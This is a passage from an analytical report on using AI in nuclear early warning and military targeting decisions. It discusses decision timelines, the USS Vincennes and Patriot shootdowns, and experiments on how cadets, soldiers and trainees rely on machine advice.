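Russia and China may be adding AI to early warning, but this is inferred from their motives, without the kind of documents that exist for the American programmes. Both countries face the same short flight times as the United States, and Correll describes America's nuclear rivals as modernising their systems. The Pentagon may know more from secret intelligence, but on public evidence, the claim that the United States has to keep up with its rivals in this field rests mostly on guesswork about what they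 are doing.

### Where the saved minutes go

The main argument for speed is that it gives leaders more time to think. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports that Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, made this argument in a January 2025 debate with Scharre. The longer staff take to work out what is happening, the less time the president has to decide. If software can recognise a launch and calculate its path sooner, she argued, it will "expand the decision space". Hays adds that clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more participants.

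Blair's timeline allows only about three minutes to assess a launch before the calls and briefings begin, so cutting the processing delay from five seconds to two makes no practical difference. AI would save minutes only if people accepted its assessment with much less checking of their own.

Even so, suppose AI saves all three minutes of assessment. The illustrative timeline below loosely follows Blair's. It assumes that the first warheads land 30 minutes after launch, and that missiles leave their silos ten minutes after an order.

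| Minutes after the enemy launch | Without AI | With AI, more thought | With AI, faster response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The president's briefing ends | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Ground radars confirm the attack | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| The president gives an order | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| US missiles leave their silos | 27 | 27 | 24 |
| **Time between briefing and order** | **7 minutes** | **10 minutes** | **7 minutes** |

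In the middle column, the president gets three more minutes to think. In the last column, the president thinks for as long as before and gives the order a minute before the radars confirm the attack. Software can't make the radars confirm it sooner, because the missiles first have to come into view. A faster response can therefore mean deciding without radar confirmation, the best independent evidence that the warning is true.

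A government might still choose the faster response because it fears losing its forces before they can launch. Launching at minute 24 leaves six minutes before the first warheads land, compared with three at minute 27. Planners who are unsure when the warheads will arrive, or whether every message will get through, would value the extra three minutes. This fear is stronger in a country that keeps most of its weapons in silos or at airfields than in one that can rely on its submarines to survive.

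The time AI saves could also make a hurried launch possible. Hays gives a range of 15 to 30 minutes' warning for intercontinental attacks. If the warheads would land after 20 minutes, the president would have to order a launch by minute 10. Without AI, the briefing would only just have ended by then, and the only realistic choice would be to wait out the attack. With AI, the president would have three minutes to order a launch based on a satellite warning alone.

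Rivals can't see how a president spends the minutes AI saves. Up to minute 14, the two columns with AI look the same. A rival that hears American generals praise speed may plan for the faster response and shorten its own procedures in case it needs to react. Correll says that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for tasks including sensing and command and control will have a "possibly existential advantage", a view that gives nations little reason to go slowly. A rival could also cancel out the saved minutes with weapons that give less warning, such as hypersonic missiles or submarines closer to the coast.

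Faster warning isn't necessarily threatening. A country with no plans to attack first loses nothing when its opponent becomes harder to surprise, and it may benefit if the opponent feels safer. It does lose if the opponent's system produces a false alarm, because there is then less time to discover the mistake or call to explain. This argument rests on incentives, not on any known case in which AI sped up a nuclear crisis. But American officials do seem to want a faster response as well as more thought. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that ambition from the head of the planned US missile shield.

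### AI that checks the warning

One response is to build AI that verifies warnings without speeding up the decision. Higgins recommends using AI to support nuclear decisions without necessarily making them faster. The electronic locks on most US nuclear weapons, which prevent anyone from arming them without the right codes, offer a precedent. Hays notes that their designers deliberately slowed the process to leave time for a last human check.

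Good intentions wouldn't be enough to protect the saved minutes. Procedure would have to guarantee at least the following:

- **Independent evidence:** staff never count the AI's confirmation as a second source if it used the same data that set off the alarm.
- **A minimum wait:** staff don't recommend a launch until ground radars have had time to detect the missiles, however early the AI reports.
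- **Visible rejections:** operators can see the warnings that the AI has dismissed.
- **A fallback:** crews regularly practise without the AI, so that they can still work if it fails.
- **Measurement:** planners record in exercises whether earlier warnings lead to longer discussion or to earlier orders.

Higgins proposes independent sources and a fallback, and suggests running several models trained on different data. Running several models would help if one training set were faulty, but much less if they all used data from the same satellite.

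The minimum wait would be the hardest of these to keep. An attacker might destroy or jam the radars first, and then waiting for them would be pointless. The procedure would need an exception for that, but in a crisis a broken radar could look like an attacked one. The procedure also could not bind the president, who has sole authority over US nuclear weapons, so it could govern only what staff report and recommend, and when.

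AI that verifies warnings would itself need checking. The United States certifies its main warning satellites for nuclear use, which Hays describes as a rigorous process to ensure that they perform exactly as intended, even under attack. He warns that newer networks, which mix military and commercial satellites, are being deployed faster than anyone can decide how to certify them. A detection by a certified satellite might justify waking the president, but it is unclear how much weight staff should give data from the newer networks.

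Software that keeps learning is even harder to certify. DIU wants continuously updated models of enemy weapons, and it favours bidders who can automate retraining. Engineers might certify one version, and retraining could change its behaviour a week later. They could freeze the model until they had retested it, but Stengel points out that new foreign weapons have to be added to the training data, and a frozen model wouldn't have been trained on them.

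### Training for an attack that has never happened

In the 2025 debate, Scharre's main objection to Mineiro was that nobody has data on nuclear war to train an AI with. He argued that AI performs badly in situations outside its training data, and that a nuclear crisis is one.

This objection is weaker for detecting a launch than for recognising an attack. Satellites record real missile events every month, and a rocket's exhaust looks much the same whether it carries a warhead or a dummy. But an attack might combine hundreds of simultaneous launches with jammed communications, attacks on satellites and nuclear explosions that could disrupt radio signals, and no sensor has recorded that combination.

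Scharre's claim about AI in general is also less accurate now, because general-purpose models have become much better at unfamiliar problems since January 2025. The claim still applies to narrow software that sorts missile tracks by their resemblance to past ones. Human officers have never experienced a nuclear attack either, but they can ask what else might explain a strange signal and phone someone who may know.

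The same shortage limits testing. To know whether an AI can catch false alarms, engineers need cases that fooled the sensors or the computers, and few are public. If an AI correctly identified all five of the main false alarms of 1979 to 1983, its failure rate in such cases could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The earlier base-rate example assumed that an independent AI would wrongly confirm only 5% of false alarms, and the historical record is far too small to demonstrate that.

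Simulated data can fill some of the gaps, and DIU counts the ability to generate or use it as another differentiator. The physics of rockets, sunlight and sensors is well understood, so engineers can simulate a thousand missiles rising together or the sun at every angle to a satellite over a year. A model trained on such data might have recognised the reflection that fooled Oko in 1983. Engineers can also reproduce known faults, such as the failed chip of June 1980.

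Engineers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and they have to guess how an enemy would try to deceive the system. They also choose how often simulated attacks occur. If attacks come on one simulated day in ten, the model may greatly overestimate how likely a real attack is unless someone corrects for it. Testing the model in the same simulator wouldn't expose a mistaken assumption, because the training and the test would share it. An enemy might also tamper with the training data, as Hays describes in his scenario of a crisis with Russia. Engineers would also have to keep simulated attacks well away from the live warning network, to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979.

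Scharre worries most about an AI that performs well for years and then fails in a crisis. An officer might see it classify thousands of peacetime tracks correctly every month and come to trust it completely. But the officer would have no comparable record of how it behaves when missiles are flying and the enemy is trying to deceive it.

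## The USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

Air-defence crews have already had to decide in combat how far to trust software much simpler than today's. Aegis, a US Navy combat system for warships, and Patriot, a US Army missile system, both track aircraft by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. In these incidents, both systems followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data.

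Researchers often treat the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns as opposite mistakes. The US Navy's own inquiry contradicts the claim in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner". In the paper's account, the crew rejected this identification, which would make the shootdown a case of algorithm aversion. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites the Patriot losses as a military example of automation bias, but the crew that shot down a British jet had less evidence that the machine was wrong than that term implies.

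### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Four minutes after the ship opened fire on them, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route passed almost directly over the ship.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks and many of the buttons operators pressed.

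| Minutes after detection | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in Aegis (feet) | In the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 900 | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 3 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 4 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge |
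| 5 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire, though he had planned to shoot at this distance |
| 6 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of falling altitude soon begin |
| 7 | 12 | 12,370 | The captain turns the firing key |

The airliner had been climbing throughout its flight when two missiles hit it, about 40 seconds after the captain turned the firing key. All 290 people on board died.

The captain, William Rogers, had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, which threw books and equipment off the desks.

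Rogers followed the air picture mainly through what his staff told him. The large screen in front of him could not show live altitude. To see it, an operator had to select the aircraft and check a smaller readout at a console. In the last minute, a petty officer who coordinated the air tracks kept calling out, and by the end yelling, that the aircraft was descending. Rogers's senior air-warfare adviser passed this on as fact without looking at his own readout. The adviser later told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

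Nobody has fully explained the false altitude reports. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the petty officer mixed up altitude with distance, which was in fact falling, or read out distances that listeners took for altitudes.

The F-14 report began with a reading from the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which queries aircraft transponders by radio and receives a code in reply. Flight 655 sent only a Mode 3 code, which both civil and military aircraft use, but the supervisor's IFF readout briefly showed a Mode 2 code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The readout did not automatically follow a moving aircraft, and the supervisor had left it set to the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The Mode 2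 code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, and the weather that day carried signals unusually far.

### What the record supports

Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude, course, speed and transponder code, but it could not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense report that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. The radar operators could not tell how big the aircraft was. The crew labeled the track in the system, first as "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing order covering every track from Iran, and then as an F-14.

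The crew therefore had no correct identification to reject, but they did fail to use correct data. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the system's information, he "might not have engaged". The 2026 paper's claim seems to be a stronger version of one in a study it cites, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which presents the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation. That description is easier to defend, since the adviser trusted colleagues over a more accurate machine. But he never looked at the readout, so he didn't weigh the two sources and choose the worse one.

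The F-14 label fits the definition of automation bias at least as well. After the supervisor's report, the petty officer queried the aircraft again and received only the Mode 3 code. The crew kept the F-14 label even though they now had evidence against the reading it came from.

It is less certain that correct altitude reports would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably wasn't decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe had reasons to play down the error. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists his first public claims, including that the aircraft was diving and that it was outside its air corridor, both of which Fogarty found to be false. Still, some evidence supports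 Crowe's point about ambiguity, since Iranian military aircraft had used civil codes and followed airline routes before.

On a normal day, an aircraft taking off from Bandar Abbas was more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. The airport had six airline flight numbers on its schedule for 3 July, while its F-14s had flown about one patrol a day over the previous week. But 3 July was not a normal day, and eleven Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off from the same airport during a battle with US forces in April.

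The aircraft's failure to answer the ship's radio warnings should have counted for little, because an F-14 and an airliner could both have stayed silent. The ship sent five of its nine warnings on a military frequency, and the Navy had briefed arriving ships that airliners would not answer on it. The other four went out on the civil distress frequency but did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The airline pilot was probably busy talking to air traffic controllers.

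Some of the crew on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, thought the aircraft was an airliner. The ship's captain judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. His decision was easier than Rogers's, since the Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft wasn't flying towards it. But his reasoning shows that a calmer crew could have doubted the danger even if they believed the F-14 report.

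### The Patriot losses

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Just before midnight GMT on 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how this happened. The software classified tracks by their flight profile and other features, including whether they answered an IFF query. Engineers had based its criteria for anti-radiation missiles on many missile types from around the world, so the criteria were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired.

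The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted Mode 1 codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They couldn't see the wider air picture, which might have shown a friendly aircraft on its way home.

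Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, including the missile's flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. Hawley was an Army engineering psychologist who studied the incidents, but he mentions the figure only in passing, and the British board had the witness statements and the wreckage. The difference matters because a minute was perhaps long enough to radio the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds the crew could only have accepted or refused what was on the screen. The British board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

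In early April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the software classified it as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). By then the Army had introduced measures meant to put humans firmly in control, Breaking Defense reports. Less is public about this launch. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both losses, but its full report is classified, and the published summary does not describe the F/A-18 crew's last moments.

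According to the summary, Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

Those numbers are another example of the base-rate problem. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on only 2 of 41,000 sorties, or about 1 in 20,000, but those two errors made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US batteries. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at the defended areas instead of nine, the same two errors would have made up about 2% of engagements. How reliable the same software and habits of trust appear therefore depends on how many real missiles arrive.

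### How the Army trained its crews to trust Patriot

Hawley traces the losses to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem. Crews heard little about it and kept practising what an Army board of inquiry called "rote drills". According to Hawley, Patriot had a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions.

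An Army briefing added that officers had trained mostly on ballistic missiles for twelve years. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes the briefing's finding that some of the skills needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

Hawley calls the result automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. The term poorly fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado if it requires a person to ignore evidence at hand. The crew had a missile symbol, no IFF reply and no wider picture of the airspace. They might have asked how likely Iraq was to fire an anti-radiation missile at them, but their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. The Army's doctrine already placed unwarranted trust in the automation, and Hawley warns against putting too much blame on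 operators who did what the Army had taught them.

### Why human approval failed in both cases

A person decided to fire at both Flight 655 and the Tornado.

| | USS Vincennes | Patriot and the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | Correct altitude and code, no identification | Wrong classification as a missile |
| Crew's belief | A descending F-14 | A missile, as the software indicated |
| Other evidence within reach | Altitude readouts, an airline timetable, the crew of the Sides | Other units, by radio relay |
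| Time to decide | Under four minutes for the captain | About one minute |
| Default setting | Every aircraft from Iran is an assumed enemy | Criteria cover missiles from around the world |
| Approval | The captain, with his commander's agreement | The crew, under self-defence rules |

Rogers told his commander in Bahrain over the radio that he intended to shoot down an F-14. The commander agreed, but told him to warn the aircraft first. The commander had no usable live data from the ship and could not check the identification, so his approval added no new evidence. A third officer's approval on the same basis would not have made Flight 655 any safer.

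The Patriot crew checked for themselves with an IFF query. But the software had already counted the lack of an IFF reply as one reason to classify the Tornado as a missile. The broken transponder distorted both the software's classification and the crew's check, much as an AI that used Oko's images could have repeated the satellite's error in 1983. A phone call to someone who knew the flight schedule would have been a better check, because it would not have depended on the transponder.

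The default settings also meant that missing information counted against the aircraft. On the Vincennes, an aircraft from Iran was assumed to be an enemy until proved otherwise. Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft he faced as a threat even without the F-14 label. Crist ordered his command to correct the guidance behind that default. In Kuwait, an aircraft with a broken transponder looked more like a missile, although broken transponders were a known problem. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the military had seen encrypted IFF perform badly in many exercises and never properly fixed it.

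The investigators explained the two errors differently. Fogarty judged the Vincennes's battle doctrine sound and recommended no change to the rules of engagement, which he thought Rogers had applied correctly. He suggested that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role in the error. He found no negligence, and the Secretary of Defense told Central Command to withdraw its administrative censure, according to the Department of Defense. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case either, but the British board listed the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training among the contributory factors. Replacing the crew in Kuwait would have done little, since the next one would have had the same rules and training. Another crew on the Vincennes might have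 read the altitude correctly, but it would have worked under the same pressure.

In a 2024 study, Kahn and colleagues describe Army practice with Patriot as biased towards the system and Navy practice with Aegis as biased towards the human. They argue that doctrine, training and certification can lead people to use similar technology in very different ways. They also conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. The Vincennes case supports this conclusion, because the Navy had left identification to people and the crew still misidentified the aircraft.

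Hawley describes a new coordination centre for Patriot battalions, a concept the Army later borrowed from the control room of the Navy's Aegis cruisers. It would give the people deciding whether to fire a fuller picture of the situation. In an operational test of the upgraded system, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too common. He blames much of this on poor training, and describes repeated failures to learn from experience. Although specialists had discussed the Vincennes widely, he found no mention of it in twenty years of the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot.

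More human control is not always the remedy. Kahn (2025) points out in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. Launch conditions vary little, and engineers can test the computer in them thousands of times. Identifying an unknown aircraft in a war is much less repeatable, and the information needed may be in a timetable or another unit's records.

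### From written rules to learned systems

Most of these problems could recur with AI. A learned system can also have a bad default, or show an officer a conclusion without the one number that would show it was wrong. Some of the remedies are simple. After the Vincennes incident, Crowe and Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screen, and Crowe suggested marking each aircraft as "ascending" or "descending".

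Other remedies depended on the software having written rules. The British board could identify the exact flaw in Patriot's criteria, which were too broad for the threat from Iraq, and engineers could narrow them. A neural network has no written rules to edit. Engineers can retrain it with more examples of descending jets, but they must then test whether it has become worse at something else. It is also harder to teach a crew when to doubt a neural network. Patriot's developers knew from tests that it misclassified aircraft, and the Army could have included those cases in crew training. Some of a neural network's errors may not appear until it is used in conditions that nobody tested.

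Systems that follow written rules can still fail in unexpected ways, though. In the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud killed 28 Americans in a barracks after a Patriot battery failed to track it. According to a GAO finding reprinted by The Register, a software fault had caused a tracking error that grew the longer the computer ran. But once engineers knew of the fault, they could find and correct the calculation responsible.

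*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that operators cannot make up for them once a system is in service. The Patriot losses support this argument, since the crew in Kuwait could not have narrowed the software's criteria in one minute. ARI also wants the military to certify such systems before it awards contracts, but certification alone would not have ensured that the missing Mode 1 codes were loaded or that the battery's radios arrived on time.

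A machine-learning system might have done better than either crew in some ways. It could have compared Flight 655's steady climb with those of earlier airliners, and checked the timetable while allowing for a delay. It could also have learned the wrong lesson from a small sample, as Rogers did. He had seen airliners keep close to the centre of their routes, so he found it suspicious that this one was three or four miles off centre, although the corridor was twenty miles wide. A model trained only on the ship's six weeks in the Gulf could have reported the airliner as abnormal for the same reason, giving Rogers what looked like independent support for his mistake.

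## Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Investigators of the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns had to infer from tapes, wreckage and testimony how far each crew had relied on its software. Experimenters can measure reliance more easily because they can choose when the machine will be wrong and have a human give the same advice to a comparison group.

Since 2024, researchers have run at least four experiments on how people use machine advice in military decisions, and the results look contradictory. American cadets mostly kept to their own judgment, Israeli soldiers trusted a machine less than a human analyst, and Australian trainee officers paid little attention to a machine's advice. But in a simulated nuclear crisis, nearly a third of the people whose AI had previously been reliable followed its advice to launch a first strike. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the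 experiments defined reliance and how often their machines were right.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

Kahn and colleagues (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and immediate feedback, then judged ten more with either ten or seven seconds for each.

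After the cadet's first answer, a supposed teammate usually offered an identification, and the cadet could keep the answer or change it. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right. In the five harder pictures, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so the researchers counted errors only in the five easier ones, where a careful look was enough to check the advice.

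The comparison group came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), who gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues picked out the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Easier pictures with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials, with right or wrong advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
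| Kept the first answer after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted prediction of error after wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how often bad advice misled each group. They appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, and in about half of those the advice was right. The last row counts only trials with wrong advice, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On that measure, the cadets' error rate was still less than half the public's. The uncertainty ranges are wide, at 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, because the cadets' result rests on 20 mistakes.

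Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion and conclude that the two groups were equally prone to it. That conclusion seems doubtful, because if half of the advice was right, cadets received right advice in about 258 trials, and 229 "rejections" would be nearly 90% of them. Many of those cadets must have given the right answer before the AI agreed with them. They had nothing to change, but Kahn and colleagues count them as having rejected the advice.

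If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, the AI offered a right answer in place of a wrong one in only about 59 trials, and the cadets accepted it in about half of them. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one in about 10% of the trials where that could happen. By this rough estimate, the cadets were fairly good at telling good advice from bad. But the estimate is sensitive to the 77% figure, which may not carry over because the practice pictures had no time limit.

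Counting changes of mind is a simpler way to measure whether the advice helped. The cadets made about 29 changes for the better and 20 for the worse, which nearly cancelled out. The public made about 78 for the better and 143 for the worse, so the AI lowered their accuracy by around four percentage points.

This adviser was right half the time on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than a coin toss. Calibrated reliance would have meant ignoring it, but the participants had no way of knowing that. The survey therefore tested whether people would trust what they could see for themselves. It could not show whether they would make good use of a machine that was usually right.

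### Why the cadets did better

The obvious explanation is training. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored higher than the public on AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. They were also more enthusiastic about its uses and more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

But within the experiment, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the researchers had controlled for the other differences, so something other than their AI classes may have protected the cadets. The earlier survey had found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it.

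Skill at the task is a plausible alternative explanation. The public got only 52% of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, even with feedback and unlimited time, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a practice test of five pictures is a crude measure of how well someone can recognise aircraft or how hard they are trying.

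The groups differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became much more familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. Their argument is reasonable for the pictures but less so for the advice, because people's idea of what an "AI algorithm" can do has changed. The cadets were 72% male and all at one American academy, while the public sample was 43% male and came from nine countries.

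Military education seems to have made the cadets more sensitive to how well an adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. The public's rates were nearly the same in both conditions (11.7% and 11.4%). For both groups, it made little difference whether the adviser was a machine or a human.

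Officers do well to pay attention to test results, and the researchers regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In this survey, though, the label was unrelated to how often the advice was right. An army that overstated its testing could mislead officers who relied on the label more easily than those who ignored it. Patriot crews heard little about the misclassifications that the system's developers had already found.

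Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that training to reduce automation bias could be effective. He added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The experiment also did not test one of the two forms of automation bias, in which people overlook a threat because the machine missed it. In the trials without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the absence of a warning could not have reassured them.

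### Israeli soldiers and simulated strikes

For *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The plan, described in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, was to have them judge intelligence about targets that came from either an AI or human analysts, and to see which source they deferred to more.

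Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was largest when the strike was likely to harm many civilians. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, which he thinks legal and ethical scholars have too often assumed without testing.

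This seriously challenges the claim that soldiers naturally defer to machines. It is weaker evidence that they check a machine's advice well, because it only compares how they treat two sources. For example, an officer who approves 90% of an AI's recommendations and 95% of a human analyst's trusts the AI less, but could still be approving nearly every bad target that either suggests. To measure automation bias, the researchers would have to give people a wrong recommendation along with evidence against it, and count how many approve it.

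It is also unclear whether the soldiers' reluctance was a mistake. Trusting a machine less than a human is algorithm aversion only if the two are equally good. A soldier might reasonably suspect that an AI is worse at noticing that a family has moved into a building, or might want a person to answer for the intelligence if civilians die. The two possible errors also have different consequences, since wrongly refusing a strike lets an enemy go, while wrongly approving one may kill people who should never have been targets.

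The researchers found that factors other than the quality of the intelligence also affected approval. Approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary, according to a reader discussing the paper's tables on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post that reprints the abstract. If so, a reviewer's feelings about the enemy may matter as much as feelings about AI, and a procedure that guards only against trusting the AI would not address feelings about the enemy.

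### Australian trainees and a strange camera

The Australian Army funded a test of whether AI labels help people decide when to shoot. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues recruited 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission 500 metres away and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. Participants fired by clicking a mouse, and were to do so only after positively identifying hostile intent.

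Some clips carried text labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial program that recognises objects on a screen. The researchers wrote the labels themselves and made some wrong. The first 54 trainees saw clear footage and seemed to ignore the labels, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27, expecting that group to need more help.

| Labels on the screen | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
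|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. With blurred footage, trainees did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones, almost certainly by chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With 27 people making 12 decisions each, it could easily have missed a real difference of up to about 12 percentage points between two kinds of label. With 54 people, the figure is about 8 points.

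The trainees did need help with one object, a camera with an unusual shape. The researchers estimated that a trainee watching clear footage of a figure in military clothing, with incorrect labels, had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the figure held a rifle and a 32% chance if it held the camera. About two-thirds of trainees would therefore have shot a person carrying the camera. On blurred footage, about 80% would have.

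Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say the trainees tended to hesitate before shooting, but this is hard to reconcile with those estimates. They cite 96.1% accuracy when holding fire was correct and 68.9% when shooting was correct. The figures make more sense if trainees who held fire were right 96.1% of the time and those who shot were right 68.9% of the time, which would mean the trainees' problem was shooting too readily.

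A correct label reading "camera" might have prevented some of those shots. The statistical model estimates one effect of labels across all the objects in a series of clips, so it can't show whether labels helped with the camera. An army would most want to know about that case, because a label is most useful when a person would otherwise misidentify the object.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the effect was weak because the trainees knew beforehand that the labels could be wrong and because people tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information. Many trainees also reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake.

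The trainees had good reason to ignore the machine. The experiment used correct and incorrect labels equally often, so this machine too was right about half the time. The results therefore can't show whether a trainee judged the labels correctly or would have ignored any machine. The researchers suggest making the labels right 80% of the time in future tests.

The trainees were also very confident, even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. This makes it risky to rely on people to know when to ask for help, because an officer who feels certain has no reason to look at the label.

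### A crisis modelled on Petrov's

The strongest evidence of over-reliance comes from an undergraduate's survey experiment with 113 people, about two-thirds of whom reported no significant relevant expertise. In a scenario loosely like Petrov's in 1983, an AI warned them of a nuclear attack while the data they saw suggested that none was coming.

Participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that the experimenter had written but attributed to a language model trained on military data.

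In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Launched a first strike | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious error earlier | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |

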